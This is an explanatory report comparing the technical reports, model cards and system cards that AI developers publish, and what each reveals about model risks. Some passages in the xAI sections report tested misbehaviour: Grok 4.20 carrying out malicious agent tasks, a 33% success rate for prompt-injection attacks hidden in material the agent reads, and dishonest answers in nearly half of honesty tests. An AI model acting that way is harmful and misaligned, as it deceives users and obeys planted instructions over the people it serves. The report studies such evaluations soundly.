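# Technical reports, model cards, system cards and addenda: the documents AI developers publish with a model

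## The kinds of document published with a new AI model

When an AI company releases a new model, it usually publishes a written account of it. The account may describe how engineers built the model, how it scores on tests, whether it could help someone make a weapon, and which safeguards the company has added, but few documents cover all of these. Depending on the company and the model, the public may receive a technical report in the style of a research paper, a model card of a few pages, a system card of several hundred pages, an addendum to an older card, a separate report on severe risks, or nothing at all. Outsiders can rarely test a model the way its developer can, so much of what they know about its dangers comes from these documents. This report examines how far the choice of document determines what outsiders learn.

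In November 2026, OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page, where the company collects such documents, had eight recent entries. One was a model card for a classifier that detects child sexual abuse material in images. Three were system cards, for GPT-6 Cyber, the image generator ChatGPT Images 2.6 and GPT-Live-1.1. Another three had "addendum" in their titles, and one of those introduced a new model, GPT-6.1 Terra, as an addition to the card of an older one, GPT-6 Astra. The last was an "October 2026 update" on GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, although Luna also had an addendum dated October 29.

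Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page, by contrast, uses one title for more than fifty entries, from the large Gemini 4 Argon to ShieldGemma 2, a small model that screens images for harmful content.

### Releases, safety frameworks and thresholds

A developer releases a model when it lets people outside the company use it, whether through an app, through a programming interface on which other firms build products, or as a download. Many releases come in stages. Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025, and Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) still called it a preview in May. Staff normally use a model before the public does, which can carry its own risks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the company's policy required safeguards on Astra even for internal use, because of the model's hacking ability and its capacity to act alone.

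A point release is a new version within an existing model family, as GPT-5.1 was after GPT-5. Developers document point releases in different ways. OpenAI covered GPT-6.1 Terra with an addendum. Google introduced Gemini 3.1 Pro as "the next iteration in the Gemini 3 series" and gave it its own model card (Google DeepMind, *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, 2026). Anthropic wrote a system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1.

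Even the version name can fail to identify a model. On August 6, 2026, OpenAI put new versions of GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna into ChatGPT, while its coding tool Codex kept running older models with the same names. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), subtitled "August Updates", distinguishes the versions by month of release.

A safety framework is a developer's standing policy on severe risks, mainly help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, serious cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. OpenAI's is called the Preparedness Framework, and Anthropic's is called the Responsible Scaling Policy. Companies revise these policies. Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is the fourth edition since May 2024.

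Each framework defines capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability at which the developer requires stronger safeguards. Google DeepMind calls these "critical capability levels". A model reaches one of them if it makes an attacker with few resources substantially more able to cause a mass-casualty event than they would be without generative AI. The company first runs early-warning tests, each with an alert score, to see whether a model is approaching the level. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) reports that the model reached the alert score for weapons of mass destruction. The company had not yet determined whether the model had reached the critical level, and released it with extra safeguards in the meantime.

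OpenAI uses two levels, High and Critical. It treated the August versions of GPT-5.6 as High in cybersecurity and in biology and chemistry, but below High in AI self-improvement. A month later, GPT-6 Astra became its first model to reach Critical in cybersecurity. OpenAI says this means that Astra, with the right tools and access, can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

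Developers judge for themselves whether a model has crossed a threshold, and their tests do not always give a clear answer. *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims* (Samadi, 2026) compares eight release documents and singles out Anthropic's reasoning about Claude Opus 4. Anthropic never determined that the model had definitely crossed its weapons threshold, but applied the stronger protections because it could not rule that out.

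### What each kind of document is for

Technical reports are the most scientific of these documents, and Google DeepMind describes them as "similar to academic papers." They explain how a model works and how it scores on tests, and often cover a whole family of models. Google's *Gemini 2.5* (2025), for instance, introduces Gemini 2.5 Pro and 2.5 Flash together with two earlier models. It came out on June 17, 2025, nearly three months after the launch of 2.5 Pro, because Google publishes one such report per family and waits until the family is generally available. Technical reports don't have to cover safety. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, found no safety evaluations in the 22-page report on the Chinese model DeepSeek R1.

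A model card is a short, structured summary of one model's intended use, data, test results and limitations. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Omni Flash Model Card* (2026) is four pages long, and in it Google writes that such cards give developers "essential, summarized information". Cards for larger models are longer. The Future of Life Institute counted 17 pages in the card for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

System cards cover the model as people will use it, inside a product with filters, monitoring and rules on access. A full one contains safety tests, an account of the safeguards and the developer's judgment of the remaining risk. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) opens by describing itself as a detailed report of the company's work to understand and reduce the model's risks. The card for OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini came to about 31 pages in the Future of Life Institute's count. Anthropic's *System Card*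 (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 is much longer, at 319 pages according to *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi. For readers who want something shorter, OpenAI also has a safety overview of GPT-6 Astra that lists the main findings and links to the full card.

An addendum amends or extends an earlier card, the base document, to cover a later version of the model or a product built on the same model. It does not repeat everything in the base document, so a reader needs both.

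Two further kinds deal only with severe risks. A framework report gives one model's results under a safety framework. Google DeepMind says it gives full results in these reports and summaries in its model cards. Its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) appeared in the same month as the model's card. Amazon published its results for one of its reasoning models as a research paper, *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon’s Frontier Model Safety Framework* (Krishna, Memelli and colleagues, 2026). A risk report is a periodic assessment that Anthropic publishes separately from any model's card. Risk reports and system cards can depend on each other. In the system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic cites its August 2026 Risk Report to explain why it had become less certain after incidents in cybersecurity tests.

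| Kind | Subject | Intended reader | Usual length | When it appears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical report | The design and test scores of a model, often of a whole family | Researchers | A dozen pages and up | With the release or months later |
| Model card | One model, in summary | Developers and other technical readers | About 4 to 17 pages | With the release; later revisions are common |
| System card | A model as deployed, with its safeguards | Regulators, researchers, journalists, the public | About 30 to over 300 pages, with exceptions | Usually on the day of release |
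| Addendum | A change to a model or product that already has a card | Readers of the base document | Varies; over 25 pages for GPT-5.6 in August 2026 | With the new version or product |
| Framework report | One model's severe risks, against thresholds | Specialists and regulators | No settled length | Around the release |
| Risk report | A developer's risks at a given time | Specialists and regulators | No settled length | Periodically |

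The column on readers is the least certain. Google's *Model Cards* site describes today's cards as technical documents for developers that regulators and end users may also learn from. Others wanted more from the documents in public comments that the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a US government agency, collected for *AI System Disclosures* (2024). The Association for Computing Machinery thought the documents should let experts evaluate a model's impact. The US Chamber of Commerce wanted a card that the "average person" could understand. Researchers at Berkeley valued the long cards but told the agency that they were "not serving the needs of users or affected people and communities". A four-page summary and a 319-page dossier suit different readers, so a developer that publishes only one of them serves only some readers.

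### Why titles are a poor guide

The names had clearer meanings at first. A team led by Margaret Mitchell proposed the model card in 2019 as a short companion to a trained model, and researchers at Meta used "system card" in 2022 for an explanation of how several models work together in one product. When NTIA surveyed the field in March 2024, it still described technical reports as the longer documents that often accompany the cards. It also found that documents with the same name varied widely in content. Meta, for example, broke down the training data for its first LLaMA model by source, but described the data for LLaMA 2 only as a "new mix" from public sources. System cards have since become longer than most of the technical reports they once accompanied. Samadi traces this growth from OpenAI's card for GPT-4, which relied on vivid examples of risk, to Anthropic's card for Claude 4, which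 included thresholds, outside testers and a formal decision about safeguards.

Despite the change, some writers still use "model card" and "system card" interchangeably. When Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a safety report, Nolan and Kahn (2025) wrote in Fortune, in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, that such a report was "also known as a 'system card' or 'model card'". They also criticized OpenAI for failing to publish a timely model card for Deep Research and instead publishing a system card weeks later. The Future of Life Institute's 2025 index uses both terms for the same document in one column of a table, where it gives the "Model Card Length" of Claude 4 as 122 pages and, a few rows away, cites pages of that document as "System Card".

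Specialists mix the names too. In *GPT-5.6*, Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) reviewed OpenAI's card under the heading "The System Card" and two sentences later called it "only an OpenAI model card". He was complaining, since he finds much in Anthropic's cards that OpenAI leaves out. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research institute Simula, calls system cards "technical reports".

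Developers are hardly more consistent in naming these documents. xAI refers to its *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) as "this model card" in the second paragraph. OpenAI calls its "August Updates" a system card in the introduction. Amazon titled its document on the Nova 2 family "Technical Report and Model Card", and Meta called its equivalent for the model Muse Spark a "Safety & Preparedness Report".

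The rest of this report therefore classifies documents by their contents and gives each title as the developer wrote it. The pledge that Google and other companies made at the White House in July 2023 is a precedent for this approach. As Nolan and Kahn quote it, the pledge called for "reports" and listed what they should include, such as tests for dangerous capabilities and the results of adversarial testing.

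By this rule, the eight-page document on Grok 4.20 is a system card. It contains refusal tests, an audit for deceptive and subversive behavior, weapons-related and hacking tests, and xAI's judgment that the model poses no significantly greater risk than earlier ones. Meta's report on Muse Spark is also a system card, because it describes the risks before safeguards were applied, the safeguards, and the risk that remained. OpenAI's "August Updates" is an addendum because, although it reports a broad set of new tests on the new versions, it refers readers to the July 9 card for the safeguards.

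Some documents belong to two classes. Google DeepMind's August 2025 card for Gemini 2.5 Deep Think is both a model card and a framework report. It has the usual summary of data, uses and limitations, then covers the severe risks one at a time, with scores. For example, the model solved 3 of the 13 hardest challenges in a test of autonomous hacking. In November 2025 Google published the two documents separately for Gemini 3 Pro. As Samadi describes it, the new model card states that the model reached no critical capability level, and the separate report contains the definitions and reasoning behind that statement. Readers who compare only the two model cards will find far less evidence about severe risk in the later one, because Google moved that evidence to the separate report.

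## Technical reports written as research papers

Like an ordinary machine-learning paper, a technical report describes the model's architecture, training data and training method, gives test results, and lists references and authors. Some reports also have a section on safety. Scientists publish their methods so that others can check and reuse them, and each part of a technical report allows a different kind of check. A good example is *DeepSeek-V4*, in which the Chinese developer DeepSeek (2026) introduced its models V4-Pro and V4-Flash.

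### What other researchers can check

The architecture section describes the network's design. V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), arranged in 61 layers. Each layer has 384 blocks called experts, and the model uses six of them for each token (a word or piece of a word), so only 49 billion parameters are active at a time. Another team can build a smaller network with the same design and check the reasoning behind it. For example, DeepSeek found that an earlier scheme for passing signals between layers often made training unstable. To address this, it restricted one matrix to non-negative entries, with every row and column adding up to 1. A reader can prove on paper that multiplying by such a matrix never enlarges the signal, however many layers the model has.

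The account of the training data is much vaguer. DeepSeek trained the models on more than 32 trillion tokens of mathematics, code, web pages and long documents, and filtered out web text that looked machine-generated. The data section doesn't list sources or give proportions, so outsiders can't rebuild the dataset or search it for copyrighted books. Other developers are often no more specific. Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report*, part of an index of AI companies' openness, gave a similar paragraph from Google a score of zero for disclosing how the company acquires its data.

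DeepSeek is far more open about the training method. It gives the learning rate, the batch size and the steps by which it lengthened the training texts from about 4,000 tokens to a million. It also reports that the model's error rate kept jumping during training, and that the jumps returned even after DeepSeek went back to an earlier saved copy. It helped to use a slightly older copy of the network to choose experts for a while, and to cap extreme values. DeepSeek says it does not fully understand why these changes work and published them so that others could investigate.

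DeepSeek names each benchmark, its scoring rule and the number of worked examples it showed the model. It ran two new base models and an older one under the same settings and included the results where the older model did better. On BigCodeBench, a programming test, V4-Pro scored 59.2 and the older V3.2 scored 63.9. Anyone can download the weights for free and rerun the public tests, but outsiders can't rerun DeepSeek's internal test of agents, on which DeepSeek reports that V4-Pro came close to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5.

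References show which ideas are new and which come from elsewhere. Readers may also need them to understand the model. A later DeepSeek report, for example, refers readers to the V3 report for any architectural details it doesn't specify. Even a long technical report may therefore depend on an older one, as an addendum depends on its base document.

Author lists can show how a developer divided the work. *A.X K2 Technical Report* (Baek, Kim and colleagues, 2026) lists 43 contributors to a Korean model in four groups: 18 in model engineering, 20 in data engineering, two in computing infrastructure and three in business and compliance. No group has safety in its name, although members of these groups may have worked on it. The acknowledgments disclose funding from South Korea's science ministry.

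### GPT-4 and the separate safety account

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) kept the form of a paper but left out most of what a researcher would need to repeat the work. It described GPT-4 as a Transformer, the standard design for language models, trained on public and licensed data and then on human feedback. It omitted the model's size, the hardware and computing power used, how the dataset was built, and further details of the training method. OpenAI cited competition and the "safety implications of large-scale models". It planned to share more details with selected third parties, who would advise it on how to weigh those concerns against the scientific value of openness.

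Test results fill much of the GPT-4 Technical Report. GPT-4 scored around the top 10% of test takers on a simulated bar exam, while its predecessor, GPT-3.5, scored around the bottom 10%. OpenAI checked whether exam questions had appeared in the training data, scored the model with and without them, and reported the lower result. It also disclosed that parts of the BIG-bench benchmark had accidentally been included in the training data, and left that benchmark out of the results.

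The GPT-4 Technical Report's main scientific claim was that OpenAI could predict GPT-4's performance before it finished training the model. OpenAI fitted a curve to the results of smaller models, each trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computing power. The curve had the form L(C) = aC^b + c, where L is the model's error and C is the computing power, and it predicted GPT-4's final error accurately. The report plots the fit, but readers can't reproduce it because OpenAI measured the error on its own private code and gave computing power only as a fraction of GPT-4's undisclosed total.

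Outsiders tried to work out missing details, such as the model's size, that an ordinary paper would have included. *Fundamentals of Generative Large Language Models and Perspectives in Cyber-Defense* (2023) complains that almost all the details needed to understand the architecture were missing, then uses the published curve to estimate the model's size at roughly 17 trillion parameters. The estimate assumed that earlier scaling laws still held and that errors on code were comparable to errors on ordinary language. A model of that size would have needed about 28 trillion tokens of training data, while the largest dataset that any developer had reported was 1.4 trillion.

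OpenAI put its fuller account of the risks in a system card, placed after the appendix in the same document. The card covers bias, disinformation, over-reliance, privacy, cybersecurity and proliferation, and describes how OpenAI had experts attack the model and what the company did to reduce harm. The main report also discusses safety improvements, but having a separate card let OpenAI set a different level of disclosure for each account. It could discuss safety in detail in the card and still treat safety as a reason to publish less in the paper about how the model worked. A safety account with its own title could also be published without a paper, as OpenAI's later system cards are.

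### One report per model family

Google also published the model card and the report at different times. It held back its one report on the Gemini 2.5 family until general availability, so people used 2.5 Pro for nearly three months with at most a model card, which itself came late. The model changed in the meantime. By May 9, the Google DeepMind card already covered two versions, one from March and one from May.

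A report on a model family also becomes outdated as the developer adds models. Google released Gemini 2.5 Deep Think about six weeks after the report on the 2.5 family. It trained Deep Think with new reinforcement learning techniques, which reward a model for good answers, and gave it a curated set of solutions to mathematics problems. Google DeepMind still referred readers of the Deep Think card to the family report for more detail on the series.

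When a Google spokesperson described this practice to Fortune, the AI governance expert Kevin Bankston worried that Google might stop publishing separate test results for fine-tuned versions, such as models adapted for coding or cybersecurity, which can behave very differently from the original. Specialized versions can still get their own safety results, though in the shorter format. The Google DeepMind index has separate cards for Deep Think and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use, and the Deep Think card contains a full set of severe-risk results.

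Google now seems to have stopped publishing even one technical report per model family for its main models. In the *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025), Google did not promise a technical report, but wrote that the card held more essential information about the family than earlier cards had. Benchmark methods are on a separate web page, and the paragraph on architecture links to the old report on Gemini 2.5. Researchers elsewhere have had to rely on model cards. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026), which describes another developer's model, cites research reports for DeepSeek's V2, V3 and V4, but the model card for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

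This evidence is indirect, but it is fairly strong for Gemini 3, because more than a year has passed since the family's first release. It is weaker for Gemini 4, because the card for Gemini 4 Argon dates from October 2026 and a report could still follow on the same schedule as Gemini 2.5's. Google also still uses the format for Gemma, its family of open-weight models, which people can download and run themselves. It published the *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) on July 2, three months after the model card.

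### Open-weight developers

For many developers of open-weight models, the technical report is the main document. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, announced its model Kimi K3 in mid-July 2026. Its launch post (Kimi, 2026) left the details of architecture, training and evaluation to a later report. That report, *Kimi K3* (2026), came out on July 27, after a wait of about two weeks, compared with Google's three months. It is 47 pages long, according to the commentary *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*. Moonshot released the weights with the report. It also released some of the software it uses to train models and run AI agents, which The Decoder describes in *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* (2026).

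Outside researchers could start analyzing the design at once. In *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, Raschka found that nearly all the changes replaced an existing part with a more efficient one. The exception was a new way of connecting layers, which Raschka compared with DeepSeek's solution to the same problem. Rival developers read these reports too. Moonshot argued in its introduction that open-weight developers had put too little effort into building larger models, and cited DeepSeek V4 as an example of a different strategy.

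Other developers can also test a published method before they adopt it. K3 uses Kimi Delta Attention, which condenses the earlier part of a text into a memory of fixed size, however long the text is. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) reports tests of this method by another model's developers, in networks of 5 to 15 billion parameters. The method raised mathematics scores by about two to six percentage points compared with a rival method, and the developers adopted it. Their experiment supports one component of K3, at less than a hundredth of K3's size, but doesn't test Moonshot's larger claim that all the changes together made K3 about 2.5 times as efficient to scale up as its predecessor.

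The best argument for publishing a technical report is that other people can test each part of the methods it describes and build on the parts that work. A system card several times as long may contain nothing that another engineer could use this way.

Safety is where the format often falls short. The DeepSeek V4 report divides up roughly as follows:

| Part | Approximate length | Contents |
|---|---|---|
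| Architecture | 9 pages | Attention, connections between layers, optimizer |
| Infrastructure | 9 pages | Software for training and running the models |
| Pre-training | 4 pages | Data, settings, instability, tests of the base models |
| Post-training | 16 pages | Training of specialist models, merging them into one, benchmarks, office and coding tasks |
| Conclusion and references | 10 pages | Limitations, future work, sources |
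| Appendices | From page 54 | Authors, acknowledgments, evaluation details |
| Safety | No section | |

The table of contents has more than fifty headings, with no mention of safety, misuse or safeguards. Similarly, the R1 report lacked safety evaluations.

The omission of a risk assessment matters more as models improve. DeepSeek estimates that V4-Pro trails the best closed models in reasoning by only three to six months, and it tested the model's skill as a coding agent. Yet its report has no section on whether those skills would help someone break into a computer network. Google DeepMind's card for Gemini 2.5 Deep Think has much less on how the model works, but it assesses the model against a threshold for each severe risk and describes how the company monitors use, closes abusive accounts and tests whether people can get around the safeguards. The V4 report has enough detail for a reader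 to reimplement much of the model, but it doesn't show whether DeepSeek considered any of these risks or safeguards before the release.

Open weights make up for some of the missing information, because outsiders can run their own safety tests without asking the developer. But they can start only once the model is public, when the developer can no longer take back the copies people have downloaded. Monitoring and account bans don't reach someone who runs the model on their own computer, so it matters more to know what the developer found before release.

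A research paper can include safety findings. Amazon published its threshold results for Nova 2.0 Lite in one, and OpenAI attached a whole system card to its paper on GPT-4. DeepSeek could have added a safety section to its report of more than fifty pages without changing the format.

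## Short model cards

Model cards began as a response to a different gap in research papers. Researchers had compared models mainly by a single score on a whole test set, according to *Aspirations and Practice of Model Documentation* (2022), and a good average can hide a model's failures for some people. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) cited commercial face recognition software that failed to detect the face of Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student. The paper proposed that developers publish a record of one or two pages with each model, and was presented at a conference in January 2019.

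### The 2019 template

The template has nine fields:

- Model details: developer, date, version, type, license and contact address
- Intended use: the tasks and users the developer had in mind, and uses that are out of scope
- Factors: groups of people, instruments and environments that may affect performance
- Metrics: the measures, the reasons for choosing them, and their uncertainty
- Evaluation data: the test sets and why the developer picked them
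- Training data: the same details where possible, or at least the mix of groups in the data
- Quantitative analyses: results for each factor and for combinations of factors
- Ethical considerations: sensitive data, possible harms and steps to reduce them
- Caveats and recommendations: gaps in the testing and advice to users

The most distinctive request was for separate results by group and by condition of use, such as the type of camera or the lighting. A sample card for a smile detector shows why. When the detector labeled someone as smiling, it was wrong much more often for older men than for other groups, but among men as a whole it was more likely to miss a real smile. Another sample card compared two versions of a classifier for toxic comments. The first did badly on sentences containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian", and the second treated those terms more evenly. Because results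 could change between versions in this way, Mitchell and colleagues wanted a new card with every release.

Google's current guide, *Explore a model card*, sorts the usual contents under four headings: summary, usage and limitations, implementation, and evaluation. None of the four includes results by group, although Google DeepMind's page about model cards still says that a card could show whether a model's performance varies with skin color or region. Its card for Gemini 3.1 Pro has no such results. They are harder to produce for a general-purpose model, because it has no single task and no obvious list of groups to test.

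Reporting results by language would be an easy place to start. xAI tests whether its Grok models refuse harmful requests in six languages, but publishes only one combined rate. Its *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) discloses that a faulty setting had restricted this test to English prompts in earlier cards. If those cards had given a rate for each language, as the 2019 template suggests, the missing languages would have been obvious.

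### The Gemini 3.1 Pro card

The Gemini 3.1 Pro card, from February 2026, is nine pages long. Some fields contain figures, some only state a conclusion, and others refer the reader to another document.

| Field | What the card gives | Form |
|---|---|---|
| Description | Accepts text, images, audio and video; up to 1 million tokens in and 64,000 out | Numbers |
| Architecture, hardware, software | Nothing beyond the link to Gemini 3 Pro | Reference |
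| Training data and its processing | Nothing beyond the link to Gemini 3 Pro | Reference |
| Distribution | Six Google products and services | List |
| Benchmarks | A table of scores, with methods on a web page | Numbers and reference |
| Intended use | Agents, coding, long or mixed-media inputs, algorithm development | Description |
| Known limitations, acceptable use | Nothing specific to the model | Reference |
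| Content safety: methods, policies, mitigations | Nothing specific to the model | Reference |
| Content safety: automated tests | Five changes from Gemini 3 Pro, of 0.02 to 0.33 percentage points | Numbers without a starting rate |
| Content safety: human testers | Met the launch thresholds for child safety; otherwise similar to Gemini 3 Pro | Judgment |
| Chemical, biological and nuclear weapons | Accurate information, but too incomplete at critical stages | Judgment |
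| Cyberattacks | Reached the alert score but not the critical level | Judgment |
| Manipulation | Odds ratio of up to 3.6 for changing beliefs, against a non-AI baseline | Number without the threshold |
| AI research | 1.27 on a test scaled to human results, up from 1.04 | Number without the threshold |
| Misalignment | Almost 100% on three tests of situational awareness, inconsistent on others | Number and judgment |

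Ten fields in the newer card do little more than refer readers to the Gemini 3 Pro card. That card relies on the Gemini 2.5 report for the architecture, so a reader needs three documents. The newer card also leaves the known limitations to the Gemini 3 Pro card, although a developer choosing a model needs them as much as anything the newer card includes.

The content-safety numbers are precise but hard to use because the card gives no starting rates. A rise of 0.1 percentage points is small if the model previously broke the rules in 10% of tests, but much larger in proportion if it broke them in 0.2%. Readers can't get the starting rates from older cards, because Google DeepMind changed the tests and warns that the results aren't comparable. Staff reviewed the losses by hand and judged that the overwhelming majority were false alarms or "not egregious". One footnote gives Gemini 2.5 Pro as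 the baseline for the tone scores, but the column heading names Gemini 3.0 Pro. The footnote was probably left over from an earlier card.

On severe risks, the card is least specific where the model is closest to a threshold. It says that Gemini 3.1 Pro is better at hacking than its predecessor and has passed the alert score, but gives no test result, whereas the 2025 card for Gemini 2.5 Deep Think reported how many of the hardest hacking challenges that model solved. The row on AI research is more informative. In one task, the model cut the running time of a training script from 300 seconds to 47, compared with 94 for the human reference solution. The row also gives the model's average score, 1.27, but not the alert score, so a reader can't tell how far below it the model is. For details, Google refers readers to the framework report on the older Gemini 3 Pro, published three months earlier.

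### Safety results in six to eight pages

xAI's cards show that a short document can hold many more results. The one for Grok 4.1 is six pages long, and the one for Grok 4.20 is eight. Both cover refusals, resistance to attack, honesty and dangerous knowledge, mostly in tables. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025) gives a reason for including honesty: a tendency to deceive might make it harder to keep control of a model.

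In tests, Grok 4.20 broke the refusal policy in about 0% of ordinary chats and 1% to 2% of chats where the user tried a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around the rules. It did worse as an agent, carrying out 30% of the malicious tasks in a public test called AgentHarm. In AgentDojo, which hides hostile instructions in material the agent reads, 33% of attacks succeeded. The model scored 91% on questions about hazardous biology, compared with 61% for human experts, though xAI warns that such baselines probably underestimate specialists.

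Readers can compare this card with the Grok 4.1 card because both used the same agent tests. Attacks in AgentDojo succeeded against Grok 4.1 only 5% of the time, or 1% when it answered without reasoning first. The increase to 33% is the most important finding in the two cards, but xAI doesn't mention it. The table for Grok 4.20 has no column for earlier models, and xAI repeats in both cards that safety training can "greatly improve the adversarial robustness of our system". The test conditions may have differed, since xAI gives little detail about them. Still, a reader with both cards can find the problem in a minute, which isn't possible with Google's list of changes.

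xAI does report some setbacks openly. It writes that Grok 4.20 became easier to misuse through a system prompt, the standing instructions that a business gives the model, and links this to the model's better obedience. Elsewhere the text is more favorable than the figures. The Grok 4.1 card says that honesty training reduced lying, but its table shows dishonest answers in 46% to 49% of cases, up from 43% for Grok 4. The claim may refer to an untrained version of Grok 4.1, but the card has no figure for one.

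Other gaps are harder to spot. xAI gave outside testers an early version of Grok 4.20, but the card doesn't name them or report what they found. Its conclusion that the model adds no substantial hacking risk is based on one benchmark, where Grok 4.20 solved 53% of the challenges and did no better than the best existing models. The cards are also vague about data. Stanford CRFM's *xAI Transparency Report* gave the company a score of zero on disclosing which of its products supply user data for training.

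Longer cards haven't solved these problems. xAI now trades as SpaceXAI, and its cards have grown to about 22 pages for Grok 4.5 and 40 for Grok 4.6. SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026) says its main purpose is to describe what the model can do, and most of the added space goes to coding, office work and engineering. Safety takes up about 11 pages of the *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026). Neither table of contents lists AgentHarm, AgentDojo or the sabotage audit that the Grok 4.20 card included. SpaceXAI sells these models mainly as agents for coding and office work, but a reader of the Grok 4.6 card can't tell whether the company fixed the weakness that the eight-page card revealed.

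### Cards for choosing a model

On Hugging Face, a website where developers share open-weight models, the model card is a text file stored with the weights, and the site displays it as the model's front page. The card opens with labels for the license, languages, training datasets and parent model, which the site uses for its search filters. Below the labels, developers can write anything, but they usually describe the model and include sample code and benchmark scores. Hugging Face offers a template with a section on bias, risks and limitations, but developers can leave it out.

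The reader of a short model card is a programmer deciding whether a model suits a project. Programmers need to know whether the license allows commercial use and whether the model will run on their hardware, which a 300-page system card may not tell them. They also need safety results for the model alone, because results from a product with a filter reveal little about the safety of a model downloaded without it. Grok 4.1, for example, relies partly on a filter that screens questions before they reach the model. In xAI's tests, the filter missed 3% of direct requests for restricted biology and 20% of those disguised with a prompt injection.

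Cloud companies write similar cards for models they host. AWS's *xAI* page introduces each Grok model in one sentence and links to a card for it. Microsoft's *Grok 4* page, in its own catalog, is more useful on safety. Microsoft tested the model itself, found it "less aligned" than other models it offered, warned of a higher risk of harmful content and referred readers to xAI's card for more information. A host can give customers a short second opinion on a model, and it has its own reasons to be careful about what it sells.

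OpenAI's model card for its classifier of child sexual abuse images is much closer in subject to the 2019 examples. A classifier makes one kind of decision, so a short card can cover its main errors, missing an abusive image and flagging a harmless one. OpenAI seems to choose between the titles "model card" and "system card" by subject more than by length. For example, its *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) starts its safety results on page 3 and covers disallowed content, images, mental health and jailbreaks by page 6.

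### Brevity and evidence

Supporters of short cards argue that people will read them, can compare them and don't have to wait long for them. Google DeepMind likens them to nutrition labels. Food labels work because every producer reports the same quantities in the same units, and model cards lack that uniformity. Google argues that cards need a flexible format because models differ so much, but a flexible format makes cards harder to compare.

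Even one company's cards can be hard to compare. The Grok 4.5 card showed Grok ahead on a test of exploiting software flaws, with 80.4%, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 at 0% because Opus had refused the tasks. A month later, SpaceXAI used results that other developers had obtained without safeguards, which raised Opus to 78.1% and put OpenAI's GPT-5.5 ahead of both Grok models. SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.7* (2026) reports that the model let through 3.3% of risky hacking requests. Grok 4.6 let through 6.9%, but on an earlier version of the test.

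The record on speed is mixed too. On its *Trust & Safety* page, xAI says it publishes detailed cards for each of its frontier models. But it released Grok 4 without a card, as Nolan (2025) pointed out in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) is dated six weeks after the release, and its *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025) is dated only six days after that. For the second card, xAI reused all but three of the Grok 4 tests and judged the risk low, partly because the new model was weaker.

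Grok 4.5 launched on July 8, 2026, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), but its card is dated July 14. SpaceXAI had a card ready for Grok 4.6 on launch day, August 12, as its *Introducing Grok 4.6* (2026) confirms. Five days later, the company corrected the card's results on hacking, self-harm and honesty. The changelog lists the affected tests but not the old figures, so someone reading only the revised card can't tell how large the errors were.

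The main objection to a short card is that readers have to take its conclusions on trust. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledged from the start that a card is only as reliable as the people who make it, and recommended outside audits as well. How much trust a reader needs depends on the test. Anyone with access to a model can rerun a public benchmark such as AgentDojo. But the prompts in xAI's refusal test are private, so nobody outside the company could have discovered that the test had skipped five languages. Outsiders also can't easily repeat xAI's tests of dangerous knowledge, because the company switched off safeguards for them that its customers can't remove.

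Google could fix some of this by adding a few lines to the Gemini card with the starting rates, the alert scores and a hacking result. But no single score can confirm Google's judgment on weapons, which is that the model's instructions are not complete enough at critical stages to help an attacker significantly. A reader would need to know who assessed the answers, what they asked and what they counted as complete. Explaining that would take pages, either in the card or in a separate report on the same model.

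## Long system cards

System cards have room for the kind of explanation that Google left out of its short card, but researchers at Meta first proposed the format to describe systems that combine several models. Procope, Cheema and colleagues pointed out in *System-Level Transparency of Machine Learning* that a model card describes only one model. Their example is a system that ranks posts in a social media feed. Several components process a post's text, images and video, and the system uses the results to compute a ranking. Ordinary software and human reviewers may also play a part. Even a card for every model in such a system wouldn't explain how a post reached the top of the feed.

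### From Meta's diagram to a safety document

Procope and colleagues wanted a system card to open with a diagram of the components. Readers would be able to click through to a model card for each model, or follow a sample input through the system and change it to see how the result changed. Meta announced in *System Cards, a new resource for understanding how AI systems work* that it had tried the idea on Instagram feed ranking. It still publishes cards of this kind. *Instagram Feed AI system*, updated in June 2026, explains how several models together choose and order posts, and refers readers elsewhere for suggested content.

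In the original paper, Procope and colleagues argue for transparency and write little about danger. They discuss attackers mainly as a reason to limit what a card reveals. But their reasoning for documenting the whole system also applies to safety, because the harm a chatbot can do depends on its filters, its tools and who has access to it, as well as on the model.

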